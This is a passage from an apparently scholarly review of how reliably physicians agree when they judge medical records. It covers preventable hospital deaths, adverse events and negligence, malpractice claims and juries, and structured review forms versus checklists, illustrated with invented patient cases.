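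Some of the organisation's apparent misses were probably errors by the panel, because if a single review had a reliability of 0.25, the average of five would reach only 0.63. However, such errors are unlikely to explain all 160 apparent misses.

### Why reviewers disagree

Two reviewers may disagree because they hold doctors to different standards, notice different things in the notes, or weigh the same facts differently. The studies can only partly separate these explanations.

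The simplest difference in standards is reviewer severity. Te analysed the ratings from the English weekend study and attributed about 20 per cent of their variance to it. Te also surveyed the reviewers about their background, their need for structure, their enjoyment of thinking and their anxiety about uncertainty. None of these explained who was harsh. Anxiety and the need for structure were related to how confident reviewers felt, but not to the ratings they gave. A hospital therefore could not use these traits to select consistent reviewers.

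Differences in reviewers' severity also explain only part of the disagreement. If the kappa of 0.105 is roughly the share of variance that comes from real differences between patients, about 70 per cent of the variance comes from neither those differences nor severity. Correcting every rating for the reviewer's usual severity would then raise reliability only to about 0.13.

A reviewer can be harsh on one question and lenient on another. In Camacho and Rubin's study, one cardiologist carried out 41 per cent of the reviews. He was more lenient than his colleagues about whether care met the standard, but he found more injuries and more negligence than they did. Adjusting all his answers in the same direction would have made some of them worse.

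Some evidence suggests that reviewers notice different things. In the English study, Bion and colleagues measured how well two reviewers' error counts for the same patient matched. Reliability was 0.131 for errors in treatment, 0.026 for all errors together, and 0.003 for errors in assessment and diagnosis. Knowing that one doctor had found two diagnostic errors in a record was almost no help in predicting how many the next doctor would find. The counts don't show whether the second doctor overlooked the errors or noticed the same events but did not consider them errors.

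Gaps in the notes can also lead reviewers to disagree. Camacho and Rubin found that, on most questions, reviewers agreed least about bypass patients, and they point out that surgeons' reports seldom describe an operation in enough detail to reveal a lapse. Their reviewers' comments showed how hard it was to judge from incomplete evidence. They suggest that some reviewers become cautious when evidence is missing, while others rely on their experience of similar patients. For example, if the notes do not mention a mask, one reviewer may conclude that nobody offered it, while another may decline to judge.

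Weight is the hardest of the three to measure. The lung specialist and the geriatrician both saw the blood result, but the specialist gave it more weight. Te asked a panel of clinicians and researchers which habits of thought were most likely to affect such judgements. They chose five, including availability bias, where a memorable earlier case influences the verdict on the current one. A specialist who had recently lost a patient after a similar delay might judge the wait more severely. They also chose omission bias, the tendency to consider harm from an action worse than harm from a failure to act, which would favour the doctor who waited. The panel judged these biases plausible but did not measure their effect on ratings.

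Even faultless reviewers would sometimes disagree. Physicians treat similar patients differently because the evidence often allows more than one approach, and Te argues that only better evidence can remove this part of the variation. The higher agreement on diabetes and high blood pressure fits that view. Camacho and Rubin also suspected a built-in limit to how far reviewers could agree about the quality of care, pointing out that physicians agree poorly even when they read the same heart tracing or X-ray.

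## Agreement on whether a hospital death was preventable

To call a death preventable, a reviewer has to decide what better care would have been and then estimate whether the patient would have survived with it. The notes cannot show what mask ventilation at ten o'clock would have done for the woman with COPD, so the lung specialist and the geriatrician have to estimate its effect from experience.

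The answer also depends on the wording of the question. American reviewers in the study by Manaseki-Holland and colleagues estimated the chance of preventing each death "if care had been optimal". Other researchers ask about care of an accepted standard, which is less demanding, so their reviewers should judge fewer deaths preventable. The length of survival matters too. The lung specialist thinks the woman would probably have gone home, but might doubt she would have been alive three months later.

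Most studies use a scale of four to six grades, and count a death as preventable if the reviewer puts the chance of preventing it above one half. Manaseki-Holland and colleagues had reviewers use both a five-grade scale, from "definitely yes" to "definitely not", and a number from 0 to 100. The grades explained about three quarters of the variation in the numbers, and neither scale was more reliable. But in three British reviews, the reviewer called a death definitely preventable and then put the chance of preventing it at 5 per cent or less. The researchers attributed this to momentary confusion and excluded the three reviews.

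### The American reviews

In *Preventable deaths* (1988), Dubois and Brook had at least three physicians judge each of 182 deaths from heart attack, stroke or pneumonia in 12 American hospitals. A majority judged 27 per cent of the deaths preventable, but the physicians were unanimous about only 14 per cent, so at least one physician disagreed in about half of the cases that a majority called preventable. *Rate of Preventable Mortality in Hospitalized Patients* (Rodwin, Bilan and colleagues, 2020) reports the study's kappas as 0.2 to 0.4, depending on the diagnosis. Neither percentage applies to hospitals in general, because Dubois and Brook chose hospitals with unusual death rates and studied only three illnesses.

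Hayward and Hofer (2001), in *Estimating hospital deaths due to medical errors*, analysed 383 reviews of 111 deaths in seven US veterans' hospitals. The reliability of two reviewers' combined ratings was 0.34, which implies about 0.2 for a single reviewer by the Spearman–Brown formula. Reviewers rated 22.7 per cent of the deaths as at least possibly preventable, and 6.0 per cent as probably or definitely preventable. After adjusting for the variability of the ratings and for how long each patient was likely to live, Hayward and Hofer estimated that only 0.5 per cent of the patients would have lived three months or more in good cognitive health with optimal care.

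Manaseki-Holland and colleagues later put the reliability of a single review at 0.23 in the US and 0.27 in Britain. They got the American figure by reanalysing the same 383 reviews of 111 deaths, so it does not independently confirm the earlier result. The British figure comes from new reviews, in which 22 hospital consultants read the notes of 191 patients over 65 who had come into hospital with breathing problems, much like the woman in the example. The British reviewers had a day and a half of training, and the Americans had one day.

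Reviewers called the death probably or definitely preventable in 9 per cent of the British reviews. After the researchers adjusted for differences between reviewers and other noise in the ratings, fewer than 1 per cent of deaths in either country remained in those categories.

### How noisy ratings inflate a rare count

Such a large fall is possible because unreliable reviewers overcount rare events, even if they are not biased towards blaming doctors. Suppose a hospital system has 1,000 deaths, and a death counts as truly preventable if a majority of qualified reviewers would call it preventable. Only 10 meet that standard. Another 90 are doubtful, and one reviewer in five would call each of them preventable. No reviewer would call any of the other 900 preventable.

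| | Number of deaths | Reviewers who would say "preventable" | Count with one reviewer | Count with a majority of three | Count if all three must agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truly preventable | 10 | 4 in 5 | 8 | 9 | 5 |
| Doubtful | 90 | 1 in 5 | 18 | 9 | 1 |
| Clearly unavoidable | 900 | None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000 | | 26 | 18 | 6 |

With one reviewer per death, reviewers count 8 of the 10 preventable deaths and 18 of the doubtful ones, for a total of 26 instead of 10. The errors do not cancel because there are nine times as many doubtful deaths as preventable ones. If there had been 50 of each, reviewers would have counted 40 preventable deaths and 10 doubtful ones, giving the correct total of 50.

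A majority vote among three reviewers reduces the overestimate, but still gives a total of about 18 preventable deaths, which is 80 per cent too high. The chance that at least two of the three will call a doubtful death preventable is 3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 0.104, which adds about 9 deaths to the count. For a truly preventable death the chance is 0.896, which adds another 9. Any two of these reviewers would agree on 97 per cent of the deaths, with a kappa of 0.37, so they are not unusually poor.

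Hayward, Heisler and colleagues (2007) reached a similar result by simulation, using data from published and unpublished studies of preventable deaths. A majority vote of three reviewers, whose average had a reliability of about 0.45, could overstate the rate of preventable deaths by 50 to 100 per cent compared with a reliable measure, such as one using 50 reviewers per case. They expect substantial overcounting when the true rate is below 20 per cent and reliability is low to moderate, unless researchers correct for it. Forster, O'Rourke and Shojania (2007), in *Combining ratings from multiple physician reviewers helped to overcome the uncertainty*, also found that single reviewers tended to overestimate adverse events and that more reviewers improved accuracy.

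Requiring all three reviewers to agree produces the opposite error, an undercount, with only 6 preventable deaths found in the example. A much larger panel might therefore have found a rate between Dubois and Brook's figures of 14 and 27 per cent.

The statistical correction moves ratings towards the average. In the earlier example, a single rating of 60 gave a best estimate of 26, below the cut-off of 50. In the British data, the middle half of the ratings ran from 3 to 28 per cent before correction and from 7 to 18 per cent after it, while the median rose only from 10 to 11 per cent.

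The cut-off causes a problem even when the ratings are corrected. *Ranking hospitals on avoidable death rates derived from retrospective case record review* (Abel and Lyratzopoulos, 2015) gives the example of 100 deaths that each had a 20 per cent chance of being preventable. Better care would have saved about 20 of these patients, but counting only deaths with a chance above 50 per cent gives zero. The paper suggests multiplying the average chance by the number of deaths to estimate the number of preventable deaths. This also avoids the inflation, because random errors largely cancel out in an average.

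In the British ratings, the average chance that a death was preventable was 17.5 per cent. The same reviews can therefore be used to estimate that about one death in six was preventable, or one in 11, or fewer than one in 100. The highest estimate is right only if a rating of 10 means a 10 per cent chance, and Manaseki-Holland and colleagues know of no evidence that it does. A higher rating may indicate a more preventable death without being an accurate probability. A physician who writes 10 to mean "I can't rule it out" adds a tenth of a death to the total each time. The lowest estimate has the same weakness, because it depends on whether a rating of 50 means an even chance.

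### Avoidable deaths in English hospitals

In *Avoidability of hospital deaths and association with hospital-wide mortality ratios*, Hogan, Zipfel and colleagues (2015) examined whether English hospitals with high death rates also had more avoidable deaths. Their nationally representative sample consisted of 100 random deaths from each of 34 hospital trusts. The 67 reviewers were experienced doctors, a third of them recently retired, and none had a previous connection with the trusts whose notes they read. They had a day of training, written guidance and a structured form.

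Each reviewer first decided whether a problem in care had contributed to the death. If it had, the reviewer graded how avoidable the death was on a six-point scale, where 4 meant "probably avoidable, more than 50-50". A reviewer could therefore find that a problem had contributed to a death that nobody could have avoided.

Reviewers judged 123 of the 3,400 deaths avoidable, or 3.6 per cent, including only four they called definitely avoidable. Another 216 deaths showed some evidence of avoidability but fell below the cut-off. Abel and Lyratzopoulos's objection makes little difference. If the five grades from "slight evidence" to "definitely avoidable" meant chances of 10, 35, 65, 85 and 100 per cent that a death was avoidable, the expected number would be 137, or 4.0 per cent. The two results are close because reviewers saw no sign of avoidability in nine deaths out of ten, and the calculation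 counts each of those as zero.

Two doctors reviewed each death in a random sample of 486, and the kappa for their agreement was 0.45 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.24 to 0.66). The interval is wide because avoidable deaths are rare. At a rate of 3.6 per cent, each reviewer would have found only about 17 in the sample.

The study also guarded against overcounting by having reviewers discuss each death they thought had an element of avoidability with an expert reviewer. This should have removed some deaths wrongly judged avoidable. Deaths in which the first reviewer found no avoidability did not get the same check, so the procedure reduces the inflation in the example above but could also push the count too low.

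The rate of deaths judged preventable fell from 5.2 per cent for deaths in 2009 to 3.0 per cent for deaths in 2012/13. Better care may be one reason. Hogan and colleagues also point out that the later notes recorded more serious illness and showed do-not-resuscitate orders more clearly, that the question was worded slightly differently, and that reviewers may have become more reluctant to criticise other clinicians. If changes in the notes and the review process can lower the rate this much, a fall in the rate is weak evidence that hospitals have become safer.

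Comparing hospitals is even harder. In a trust whose standardised death rate was 10 points higher, the share of deaths that were avoidable was only 0.3 percentage points higher, a difference that could easily have been due to chance. The government still planned to rank hospitals by avoidable deaths, using 2,000 reviews a year. Abel and Lyratzopoulos calculated that this would identify about 100 avoidable deaths across some 160 hospitals, or fewer than one per hospital.

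### The dispute over American deaths

The Institute of Medicine's *To Err Is Human* (1999) estimated that preventable medical errors killed between 44,000 and 98,000 patients a year in American hospitals. It extrapolated from two studies of hospital admissions in which reviewers had looked for injuries caused by treatment. Counting deaths also required judging whether each injury was preventable and whether it had killed the patient. In *How many deaths are due to medical error?*, Sox and Woloshin (2000) could not confirm the numbers from the published literature, and found that nobody had formally assessed the reliability of the judgements about preventability.

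Rodwin and colleagues got a much lower estimate from studies that started from deaths instead of admissions. They pooled eight studies of 12,503 consecutive or randomly chosen deaths and found that reviewers had judged 3.1 per cent preventable (95 per cent confidence interval 2.2 to 4.1). Applied to all American hospital deaths, this rate would mean about 22,165 preventable deaths a year, including up to 7,150 among patients who could otherwise have expected to live more than three months.

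This is better evidence than the older extrapolations, because the reviewers judged the deaths directly. But all eight studies came from Europe and Canada, and six included errors made before the patient was admitted. The figure of 7,150 is especially weak. It is based on an assumed rate of 1 per cent, which matches the five patients out of 480 identified at one Ottawa hospital in *The prevalence of potentially preventable deaths in an acute care hospital* (Kobewka, van Walraven and colleagues, 2017).

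Hayward and Hofer's paper appeared while the Institute of Medicine's numbers were still in the news, and newspapers used it to suggest that the true toll was 5,000 to 15,000. Leape objected strongly in *How Many Medical Error Deaths Are There Really?* (2001). He had worked on the Harvard Medical Practice Study, one of the two studies behind the Institute's estimate. He argued that the Harvard reviewers had no reason to favour either answer, because they did not know how large the problem would turn out to be. But most physicians did not want to believe the Harvard results once they were out, he argued, so Hayward and Hofer's reviewers may have leaned, perhaps unconsciously, towards "not preventable".

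Hayward replied, in Patient Safety Alert's *New report confirms quality problems are extensive* (2001), that the study had begun long before the Institute's report and had no hidden agenda. Manaseki-Holland and colleagues add that the reviewers had finished and the data had been entered by the late 1990s. The reviewers are therefore unlikely to have been reacting to the Institute's report, which was published in November 1999. This does not fully answer Leape, because they could have known and disliked the Harvard study's results, which were published in 1991.

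A better reply comes from Leape's own comparison. Hayward and Hofer's 6 per cent was close to the Harvard study's 8 per cent, and the Harvard reviewers supposedly had no such bias. If Hayward and Hofer's reviewers did lean towards "not preventable", the effect on the 6 per cent was probably modest. The two sides differ mainly over the 0.5 per cent, which depends on the statistical adjustment and on guesses about how long patients would have lived. Leape criticised this step too, because 6 per cent of 111 deaths is only about seven patients. Of the 111 deaths, 49 had only one review and 33 had two.

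Kobewka and colleagues warn that reviewers may also err in the other direction, because knowing that the patient died could make an error look more deadly than it was. Reliability figures cannot show which bias is stronger, because a bias that all reviewers share does not make them disagree.

Leape also thought it unethical to treat an error as less important because the patient would have died soon anyway. Hayward agreed that such errors matter, but said that most of the problems in the study were difficult decisions about very sick patients, not obvious blunders, and that many were differences of opinion. The invented Sunday night case is an example.

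### Reviews since 2024

Recent studies have found similar rates among ordinary hospital deaths and little sign that reviewers now agree more. *Adverse events at the end of life of hospital patients* (Schouten, van Schoten and colleagues, 2024) used a national review of 2,998 deaths in 20 Dutch hospitals in 2019. Reviewers judged 3.2 per cent of deaths potentially preventable, and the rate was the same for patients with conditions that may call for palliative care, such as cancer, as for other patients.

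The Dutch reviewers counted a death as preventable if treatment had probably caused an injury, care below the expected standard had probably caused that injury, and the injury had contributed substantially to the death. They did not directly estimate whether the patient would have lived. Schouten and colleagues report how well the physicians who judged the records agreed on whether an adverse event had occurred. Agreement was 63 per cent for positive answers and 75 per cent for negative ones, which on the usual definitions corresponds to a kappa of about 0.38. Agreement on whether the death was preventable, which required further judgements, remains unknown.

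In a smaller Dutch study, *Trauma-related preventable death* (Mikdad, Hakkenbrak and colleagues, 2024), five experts from different specialties read descriptions of 36 deaths from severe injuries. They agreed more on whether the patient could have survived the injuries (kappa 0.474) than on whether the death was preventable (kappa 0.298). All five agreed on only 15 deaths, and they judged them all non-preventable. The number of errors each expert reported across the 36 cases ranged from 4 to 37.

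Rates of preventable death can be higher in selected groups of patients. *Cause and preventability of in-hospital mortality after PCI* (2024) covers 1,163 deaths after procedures to open blocked heart arteries, of which local reviewers considered 10 per cent preventable. In some of the preventable deaths, the procedure was low-risk and the doctor's decision to do it had been doubtful.

Agreement can be much higher when reviewers only have to recognise a type of error, rather than estimate whether the patient would otherwise have lived. In *Development and validation of a novel tool for identification and categorization* (2024), reviewers of 430 deaths after surgery reached a kappa of 0.89 on whether there had been a non-technical error, such as poor communication, and 0.85 on errors in decision-making.

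### Rating the care instead

Manaseki-Holland and colleagues propose that reviewers rate the quality of care given to patients who died instead of estimating whether each death was preventable, which they call "a hubristic endeavour". With enough reviews, a health system could use the ratings to compare hospitals and follow changes over time, but not to calculate the number of lives lost. Deaths would still be worth reviewing, because they presumably include more serious errors than other admissions.

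The geriatrician's belief that the woman with COPD would have died within the week would then no longer affect the verdict, but the two physicians would still disagree about whether the doctor should have waited. Earlier studies of overall quality found reliability just as low, and the trauma experts agreed more about whether patients could have survived than about whether their deaths were preventable, so removing the estimate of survival may not raise agreement much.

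The stronger argument for the proposal is that reviewers can rank cases roughly by quality of care without knowing what would have happened under different care. But they would no longer judge whether better care would have saved the patient, which is the question a bereaved family or a court is most likely to ask.

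## Agreement on medical injury and negligence

Physicians agree moderately well on whether medical care injured a patient, but poorly on whether the care was negligent. Much of the evidence comes from a method researchers developed to measure how often hospital care in New York State injured patients.

### The Harvard method

*Incidence of Adverse Events and Negligence in Hospitalized Patients* (Brennan, Leape and colleagues, 1991) reported the main results of the Harvard Medical Practice Study. The researchers sampled 31,429 records of patients discharged from 51 hospitals in 1984. They defined an adverse event as an injury that was caused by medical care, not by the disease, and that lengthened the hospital stay or left the patient disabled at discharge. They defined negligence as care below the standard expected of physicians in their community.

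Many adverse events involve no negligence. One patient in the study had a stroke during an X-ray examination of the heart's arteries. The examination was justified and the doctors did it properly, so the reviewers recorded an injury but no negligence. Another patient had rectal bleeding. His doctor did a limited examination of the bowel, found nothing and reassured him. Twenty-two months later he had colon cancer that had spread to his liver. The reviewers called this negligent, because a proper investigation might have found the cancer while it was still curable.

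The Doctors Company's *An “Epidemic” of Medical Malpractice?*, a critical commentary on the study, describes the first of the review's two stages. Nurses and records analysts checked each record against 18 criteria and flagged those that met at least one, about a quarter of the total. Supervisors then rescreened 1 per cent of the records. The original screening had a sensitivity of 89 per cent when measured against the supervisors' answers. This shows that the screeners applied the criteria fairly consistently, but not that the criteria catch every injury.

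In the second stage, two physicians independently read each flagged record and rated their confidence, on a six-point scale, that care had caused an injury. Unless that confidence was minimal, they then rated their confidence that there had been negligence. The study counted an adverse event, or negligence, when the average rating was 4 or more. If the physicians disagreed about whether there had been an adverse event, a supervising physician reviewed the record and decided.

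The physicians found 1,278 adverse events, 306 of them negligent. Brennan and colleagues estimated that 3.7 per cent of hospital stays in the state involved an adverse event and 1.0 per cent a negligent one. To test reliability, a second team reviewed the flagged records from two hospitals.

| | Adverse event | Negligence |
|---|---|---|
| Both reviews found it | 35 | 4 |
| Only one review found it | 34 | 21 |
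| Neither review found it | 249 | 293 |
| Percent agreement | 89% | 93% |
| Agreement on positive findings | 67% | 28% |
| Kappa | 0.61 | 0.24 |

The 93 per cent agreement on negligence comes almost entirely from records in which neither team found any. At least one team found negligence in 25 records, but both teams found it in only four of them.

Some of this disagreement was about how bad the care had been. When Brennan and colleagues counted even slight evidence of negligence, kappa rose to 0.49. But a looser threshold also makes positive findings more common, which by itself tends to raise kappa.

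They were also reassured that the two reviews found similar numbers of adverse events (48 and 56) and cases of negligence (13 and 16). This is weak reassurance, because two equally unreliable reviews can reach the same wrong total, just as single reviewers in the earlier example would consistently overcount preventable deaths.

The kappa of 0.61 also measures the reliability of the whole procedure, not of one physician's judgement. If the procedure was about as reliable as the average of two physicians' judgements, one physician's judgement of injury would have a reliability of about 0.44 by the Spearman–Brown formula.

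### How the threshold changes the count

Suppose the lung specialist gives a 5 and the geriatrician a 3 for whether the wait injured the woman with COPD. The average is 4, so on the ratings alone she counts as having had an adverse event. She would not count if both physicians had to give at least a 4, or if the average had to be at least 5.

The classification of many records in the Harvard study depended on whether one or both reviewers had to find an injury. Localio, Weaver and colleagues (1996), in *Identifying adverse events caused by medical care*, analysed 7,533 pairs of reviews by 127 physicians. Both physicians found an adverse event in 757 cases (10 per cent). They disagreed in the extreme in 971 cases (12.9 per cent), which presumably means that one found an injury and the other saw no real sign of one. The count would be 757 if both had to find an injury and, on that reading,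 at least 1,728 if one was enough. The study's published total was 1,278, so roughly four in ten of its adverse events were not found by both physicians.

The findings also depended on which physician reviewed the record. Even after Localio and colleagues standardised the results, the share of records in which a physician found at least slight evidence of an adverse event ranged from 9.9 to 43.7 per cent. Physicians who had reviewed more records tended to agree more.

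Researchers later used a similar method in Utah and Colorado, in the other study behind the Institute of Medicine's estimate of deaths from error. Thomas, Lipsitz and Studdert (2002) tested its reliability with three independent reviews of 500 records. Kappas between the reviews were 0.40 to 0.41 for adverse events, close to the 0.44 estimated above for a single New York physician, and 0.19 to 0.23 for negligent adverse events. The confidence intervals for negligence ran from 0.05 to 0.37, so agreement could have been barely better than chance and was almost certainly not good.

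Thomas and colleagues also found that the rates of both kinds of event depended heavily on how much confidence and consensus they required. According to California Healthline's *New Study Questions Results of 1999 Institute of Medicine Report*, the number of errors counted fell when the researchers increased the number of reviewers from one to three and required high confidence. Depending on the rules, the national estimate of deaths from error could range from 50 per cent below the Institute's figure to 30 per cent above it.

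Differences in method also complicate comparisons between countries. In 2000, Thomas compared the Utah and Colorado results with those of an Australian study and found that the methods differed in five ways. For example, the Australian researchers used two physicians per record instead of one and counted some additional types of event. With the same counting rules, the rates were 10.6 per cent in Australia and 3.2 per cent in the United States. Either Australian care was worse, or the records or the reviewers were different. The second explanation is hard to rule out, since individual reviewers within the New York study differed more than fourfold.

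### Results across studies

The Global Trigger Tool is quicker than the Harvard method and is now more common. Nurses or pharmacists spend up to 20 minutes searching each record for about 50 "triggers" that may point to an injury, and a physician then confirms or rejects what they find. Of the studies covered by *Predictive values of trigger tools for identifying adverse events in hospitalized patients*, 75 per cent used this tool and 15 per cent used the Harvard method.

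*Measurement of patient safety* (Hanskamp-Sebregts, Zegers and colleagues, 2016) pooled the results of 24 studies. Agreement between reviewers on whether an adverse event had occurred had a kappa of 0.65 with the Global Trigger Tool and 0.55 with the Harvard method. The difference was not statistically significant after adjustment for how common adverse events were. Reviewers also have a harder task with the Harvard method, because they must grade how likely it is that care caused the injury, whereas users of the Global Trigger Tool answer yes or no.

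When reviewers used the Harvard method to judge whether an adverse event was preventable, their pooled kappa was 0.48. Kappa in individual studies ranged from 0.19 to 0.76, so the pooled value is a poor predictor of a new study's result.

Agreement on adverse events was much higher in studies with five or fewer reviewers (kappa 0.80) than in studies with 6 to 20 (0.52) or more than 20 (0.54). The small groups had no more training than the others, so longer training does not explain the difference. Hanskamp-Sebregts and colleagues suggest that a few people who work closely together come to share a definition of harm. If so, agreement in a national programme with dozens of reviewers is likely to be nearer 0.5 than 0.8.

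Publication bias may also have inflated these pooled figures. But Hanskamp-Sebregts and colleagues were more worried that they found no study comparing either method with independent evidence, such as autopsies or direct observation of care.

### Malpractice claims

In *Variation in Expert Opinion in Medical Malpractice Review* (1996), Posner, Caplan and Cheney had pairs of anaesthetists judge whether the care in 103 malpractice claims was appropriate. The pairs agreed on 62 per cent of the claims, with a kappa of 0.37. In *Peer reviewer agreement for major anesthetic mishaps* (1988), 42 anaesthetists reviewed 48 reports of mishaps, and their agreement on whether the care was appropriate was highly statistically significant. That means only that they agreed more than they would have by chance, and with that many reviewers even slight agreement could be significant.

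Agreement was higher in the largest of these studies. In *Claims, Errors, and Compensation Payments in Medical Malpractice Litigation* (Studdert, Mello and colleagues, 2006), physicians reviewed 1,452 closed claims from five American insurers. The reviewers worked in the relevant specialty, had a day of training and averaged 1.6 hours per file. They judged whether the patient had been injured and whether error caused the injury. Error is close to negligence but not identical in law. A second physician reviewed about 10 per cent of the files without knowing the first verdict.

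| | Kappa, all claims | Kappa without close calls |
|---|---|---|
| Injury | 0.78 | |
| Error | 0.63 | 0.80 |
| Error in surgery | 0.80 | 0.94 |
| Error in medication | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| Error in obstetrics | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| Missed or delayed diagnosis | 0.42 | 0.63 |

These figures are imprecise because there were only 148 pairs of reviews. The 95 per cent confidence interval for error ran from 0.12 to 0.74, or from 0.32 to 0.88 when close calls were excluded. The figures for each type of claim come from about 37 pairs on average, so they must be even less precise.

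About a quarter of the claims were close calls, which the first reviewer rated 3 or 4 on a six-point scale, just below or just above an even chance of error. If the double-reviewed claims were typical of the rest, the two physicians agreed on about 90 per cent of the clear claims but on slightly less than 60 per cent of the close calls, little better than chance. A reviewer's doubt therefore seems to be a useful sign that a second reviewer may disagree. Only repeat readings of the same files could show whether the doubt came from the case or from the reviewer.

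Dropping the close calls raises kappa, but someone still has to decide those claims, and the decisions also affect the study's main result. Studdert and colleagues counted a rating of 4 or more as an error and found errors in 63 per cent of the claims that involved injuries. Their figures imply that 254 claims had a rating of 4 and 85 had a rating of 3. The share with errors would have been 45 per cent with a cut-off of 5 and 69 per cent with a cut-off of 3.

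### Why fault is harder to agree on than injury

Negligence was much rarer than injury in the ordinary hospital records, and this alone could have lowered its kappa. The claims are a better comparison because 97 per cent of them involved an injury, while the verdicts on error were more evenly divided. That should have favoured the kappa for error, but the kappa for injury was higher. The confidence intervals overlap, so this result is only suggestive.

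The cardiologists in Camacho and Rubin's study also agreed more on whether patients were injured than on whether care was substandard, probably because injuries leave clearer evidence in the notes. In the Harvard method, disagreements about injury also affect the judgements of negligence, because a physician who finds no injury does not go on to judge negligence.

However, some injuries are as hard to judge as fault. Localio and colleagues found the highest agreement on wound infections and the lowest on injuries that reviewers attributed to a failure to diagnose or treat. A wound infection is visible in the notes, but even to decide whether a missed diagnosis caused any injury, the reviewer has to imagine what would have happened if the doctor had acted sooner. Missed and delayed diagnoses also had the lowest kappa among the malpractice claims. The woman with COPD belongs in this group,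 since her complaint would be that the doctor waited.

### Claim files and ordinary charts

Reviewers may agree more easily on claim files because the patient or family has already said what went wrong, so both reviewers look at the same event. A reviewer of an ordinary chart has to find the event first, and the English weekend study showed that two doctors' lists of errors may have little in common.

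Claim files also contain more information, because litigation leads to investigations and expert consultations, and the insurer keeps what it collects. If the family of the woman with COPD had sued, the doctor on call could have explained that she refused the mask, which nobody had written in her notes.

Some of the additional agreement may have arisen because the files showed reviewers whether the insurer had paid. Studdert and colleagues could not remove this information. They told reviewers to ignore it, but warned that it may still have influenced the reviewers' judgements. Two reviewers who both treat a payment as a sign of error will agree more often, whether or not the payment was justified.

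Errors are also far more common in claims. In the Harvard reliability test, each team found negligence in only 4 or 5 per cent of the records. If one claim in 20 had involved an error, the kappa of 0.63 would have been lower, by an amount that depends on how reviewers judge cases. It would have been about 0.27, close to the Harvard figure of 0.24, if reviewers were equally accurate on every case, as the University of York's model assumes. It would have been about 0.52 if reviewers placed cases on a continuous scale, as tetrachoric correlation assumes. The mix of cases could therefore explain between about a quarter and nearly all of the gap between the two kappas.

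Reviewers of claims can also disagree often, as the anaesthetists' kappa of 0.37 shows. Studdert and colleagues' confidence interval is wide enough to include 0.37.

### Juries and physicians

Peters (2002), in *The Role of the Jury in Modern Malpractice Law*, cites a study of 4,000 civil trials from the 1960s in which the judge and jury agreed 78 per cent of the time. He says this compares well with agreement among physicians who review their colleagues. In one study, a hospital's internal reviewers disagreed or gave ambiguous reports on more than 30 per cent of claims. But a judge and jury hear the same witnesses and arguments, which should help them agree.

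Comparing juries with physicians on the same cases is more informative. Studdert and colleagues report the outcomes of 208 claims that ended in a trial verdict, presumably by a jury in most cases.

| | Verdict led to payment | No payment |
|---|---|---|
| Physician found error | 39 | 52 |
| Physician found no error | 11 | 106 |

The verdict matched the physician's opinion in 70 per cent of these claims, and kappa works out at 0.35. This is about the same as the agreement between two anaesthetists in Posner, Caplan and Cheney's study, and lower than the 0.63 between two physicians in Studdert and colleagues' study.

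Of the 63 disagreements, 52 favoured the doctor. Peters describes a similar pattern in the files of a New Jersey insurer whose physician consultants had classified each claim. At trial, patients won 42 per cent of the cases the consultants considered indefensible and 21 per cent of those they considered defensible. *Doctors & Juries* (2007), his later review of three decades of research, concludes that physicians win about half of the cases expert reviewers think they should lose and nearly all of those they should win.

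Peters suggests that jurors who cannot choose between opposing experts find for the defendant, because the patient has the burden of proof. Jurors may therefore see the same strengths and weaknesses in a case as a physician but require stronger evidence to find fault. This difference in threshold counts as disagreement when kappa is calculated. Another explanation, from *Doctors & Juries*, is that defendants and their hired experts are better at persuading juries to reach verdicts that independent reviewers would reject.

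The comparison has other weaknesses. Only 10 per cent of claims with errors went to trial, compared with 23 per cent of those without, so the claims that juries heard were not typical. The physicians could also see the verdict in the file, which may have increased the apparent agreement. On the other hand, each physician's opinion was a single review, so even a jury that always matched the profession's consensus would disagree with some reviewers.

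Juries can be more predictable when a case depends on one specific fact. Peters cites a study of 23 trials over oxytocin, a drug that strengthens contractions in labour. Patients won 14 of the 16 cases in which the jury heard evidence that the drug was unsuitable for them, and lost six of the other seven.

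## How much structured forms and checklists raise agreement

The oxytocin verdicts were fairly predictable because each case depended on one specific fact. A checklist turns the whole review into questions about specific facts, whereas reviewers using a structured form must still give an opinion on each part. Reviewers usually agree with each other more when they use a checklist than when they use a structured form. It is much less clear whether they agree more with a structured form than with free judgement.

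### One admission reviewed both ways

In another invented case, a man of 71 arrives at hospital at noon with a cough and a fever. A nurse measures his oxygen level at once, and an X-ray at one o'clock shows pneumonia. Nobody records a severity score, a tally of risk factors that helps doctors decide how closely to watch a patient. The doctor chooses an antibiotic that hospital policy recommends, but the man does not get the first dose until five. He recovers and goes home after five days, with a discharge letter that does not mention a follow-up X-ray.

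The lung specialist and the geriatrician first review a patient's notes using a form with the six-point scale from the English hospitals. On that scale, one significant lapse that could have harmed the patient is enough for a 1. One significant lapse that could not have harmed him gets a 3, three or more minor lapses get a 4, and one or two minor lapses get a 5. The two physicians then use a five-item checklist.

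| | Lung specialist | Geriatrician |
|---|---|---|
| Form: admission and investigations | 3 | 5 |
| Form: initial management | 1 | 5 |
| Form: before discharge | 5 | 5 |
| Form: care overall | 1 | 4 |
| Checklist: oxygen level measured on arrival | Met | Met |
| Checklist: chest X-ray within four hours | Met | Met |
| Checklist: antibiotic follows hospital policy | Met | Met |
| Checklist: severity score recorded | Not met | Not met |
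| Checklist: first antibiotic within four hours | Not met | Not met |
| Checklist: total | 60% | 60% |

Both physicians noticed the same three lapses. The specialist considers the five-hour wait for antibiotics dangerous and the geriatrician considers it minor, so one scores it 1 and the other 5. With the checklist, they only have to compare two clock times. They still disagree about how much the delay mattered but, as with the woman with COPD, the checklist has no item for that.

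### Structured forms in the United States and England

The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, developed its form to study whether a new Medicare payment system had affected the quality of hospital care. *Structured implicit review for physician implicit measurement of quality of care* (Kahn, 1989) described the original version, which dealt with particular illnesses. A year later, Rubin and colleagues adapted it for a wide range of medical and surgical patients, as part of a study that checked the verdicts of Medicare's peer review organisations.

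Many of RAND's questions have fixed answers. *Comparison of case note review methods for evaluating quality and safety* (Hutchinson, Coster and colleagues, 2010) gives the example of whether the length of stay was appropriate, given the patient's condition at discharge and the plans for afterwards. The reviewer chooses one of four answers, from "definitely yes" to "definitely no". RAND's later outpatient form, by Broder and colleagues, also specifies which sources of information to use. On both forms, the reviewer still decides what counts as appropriate.

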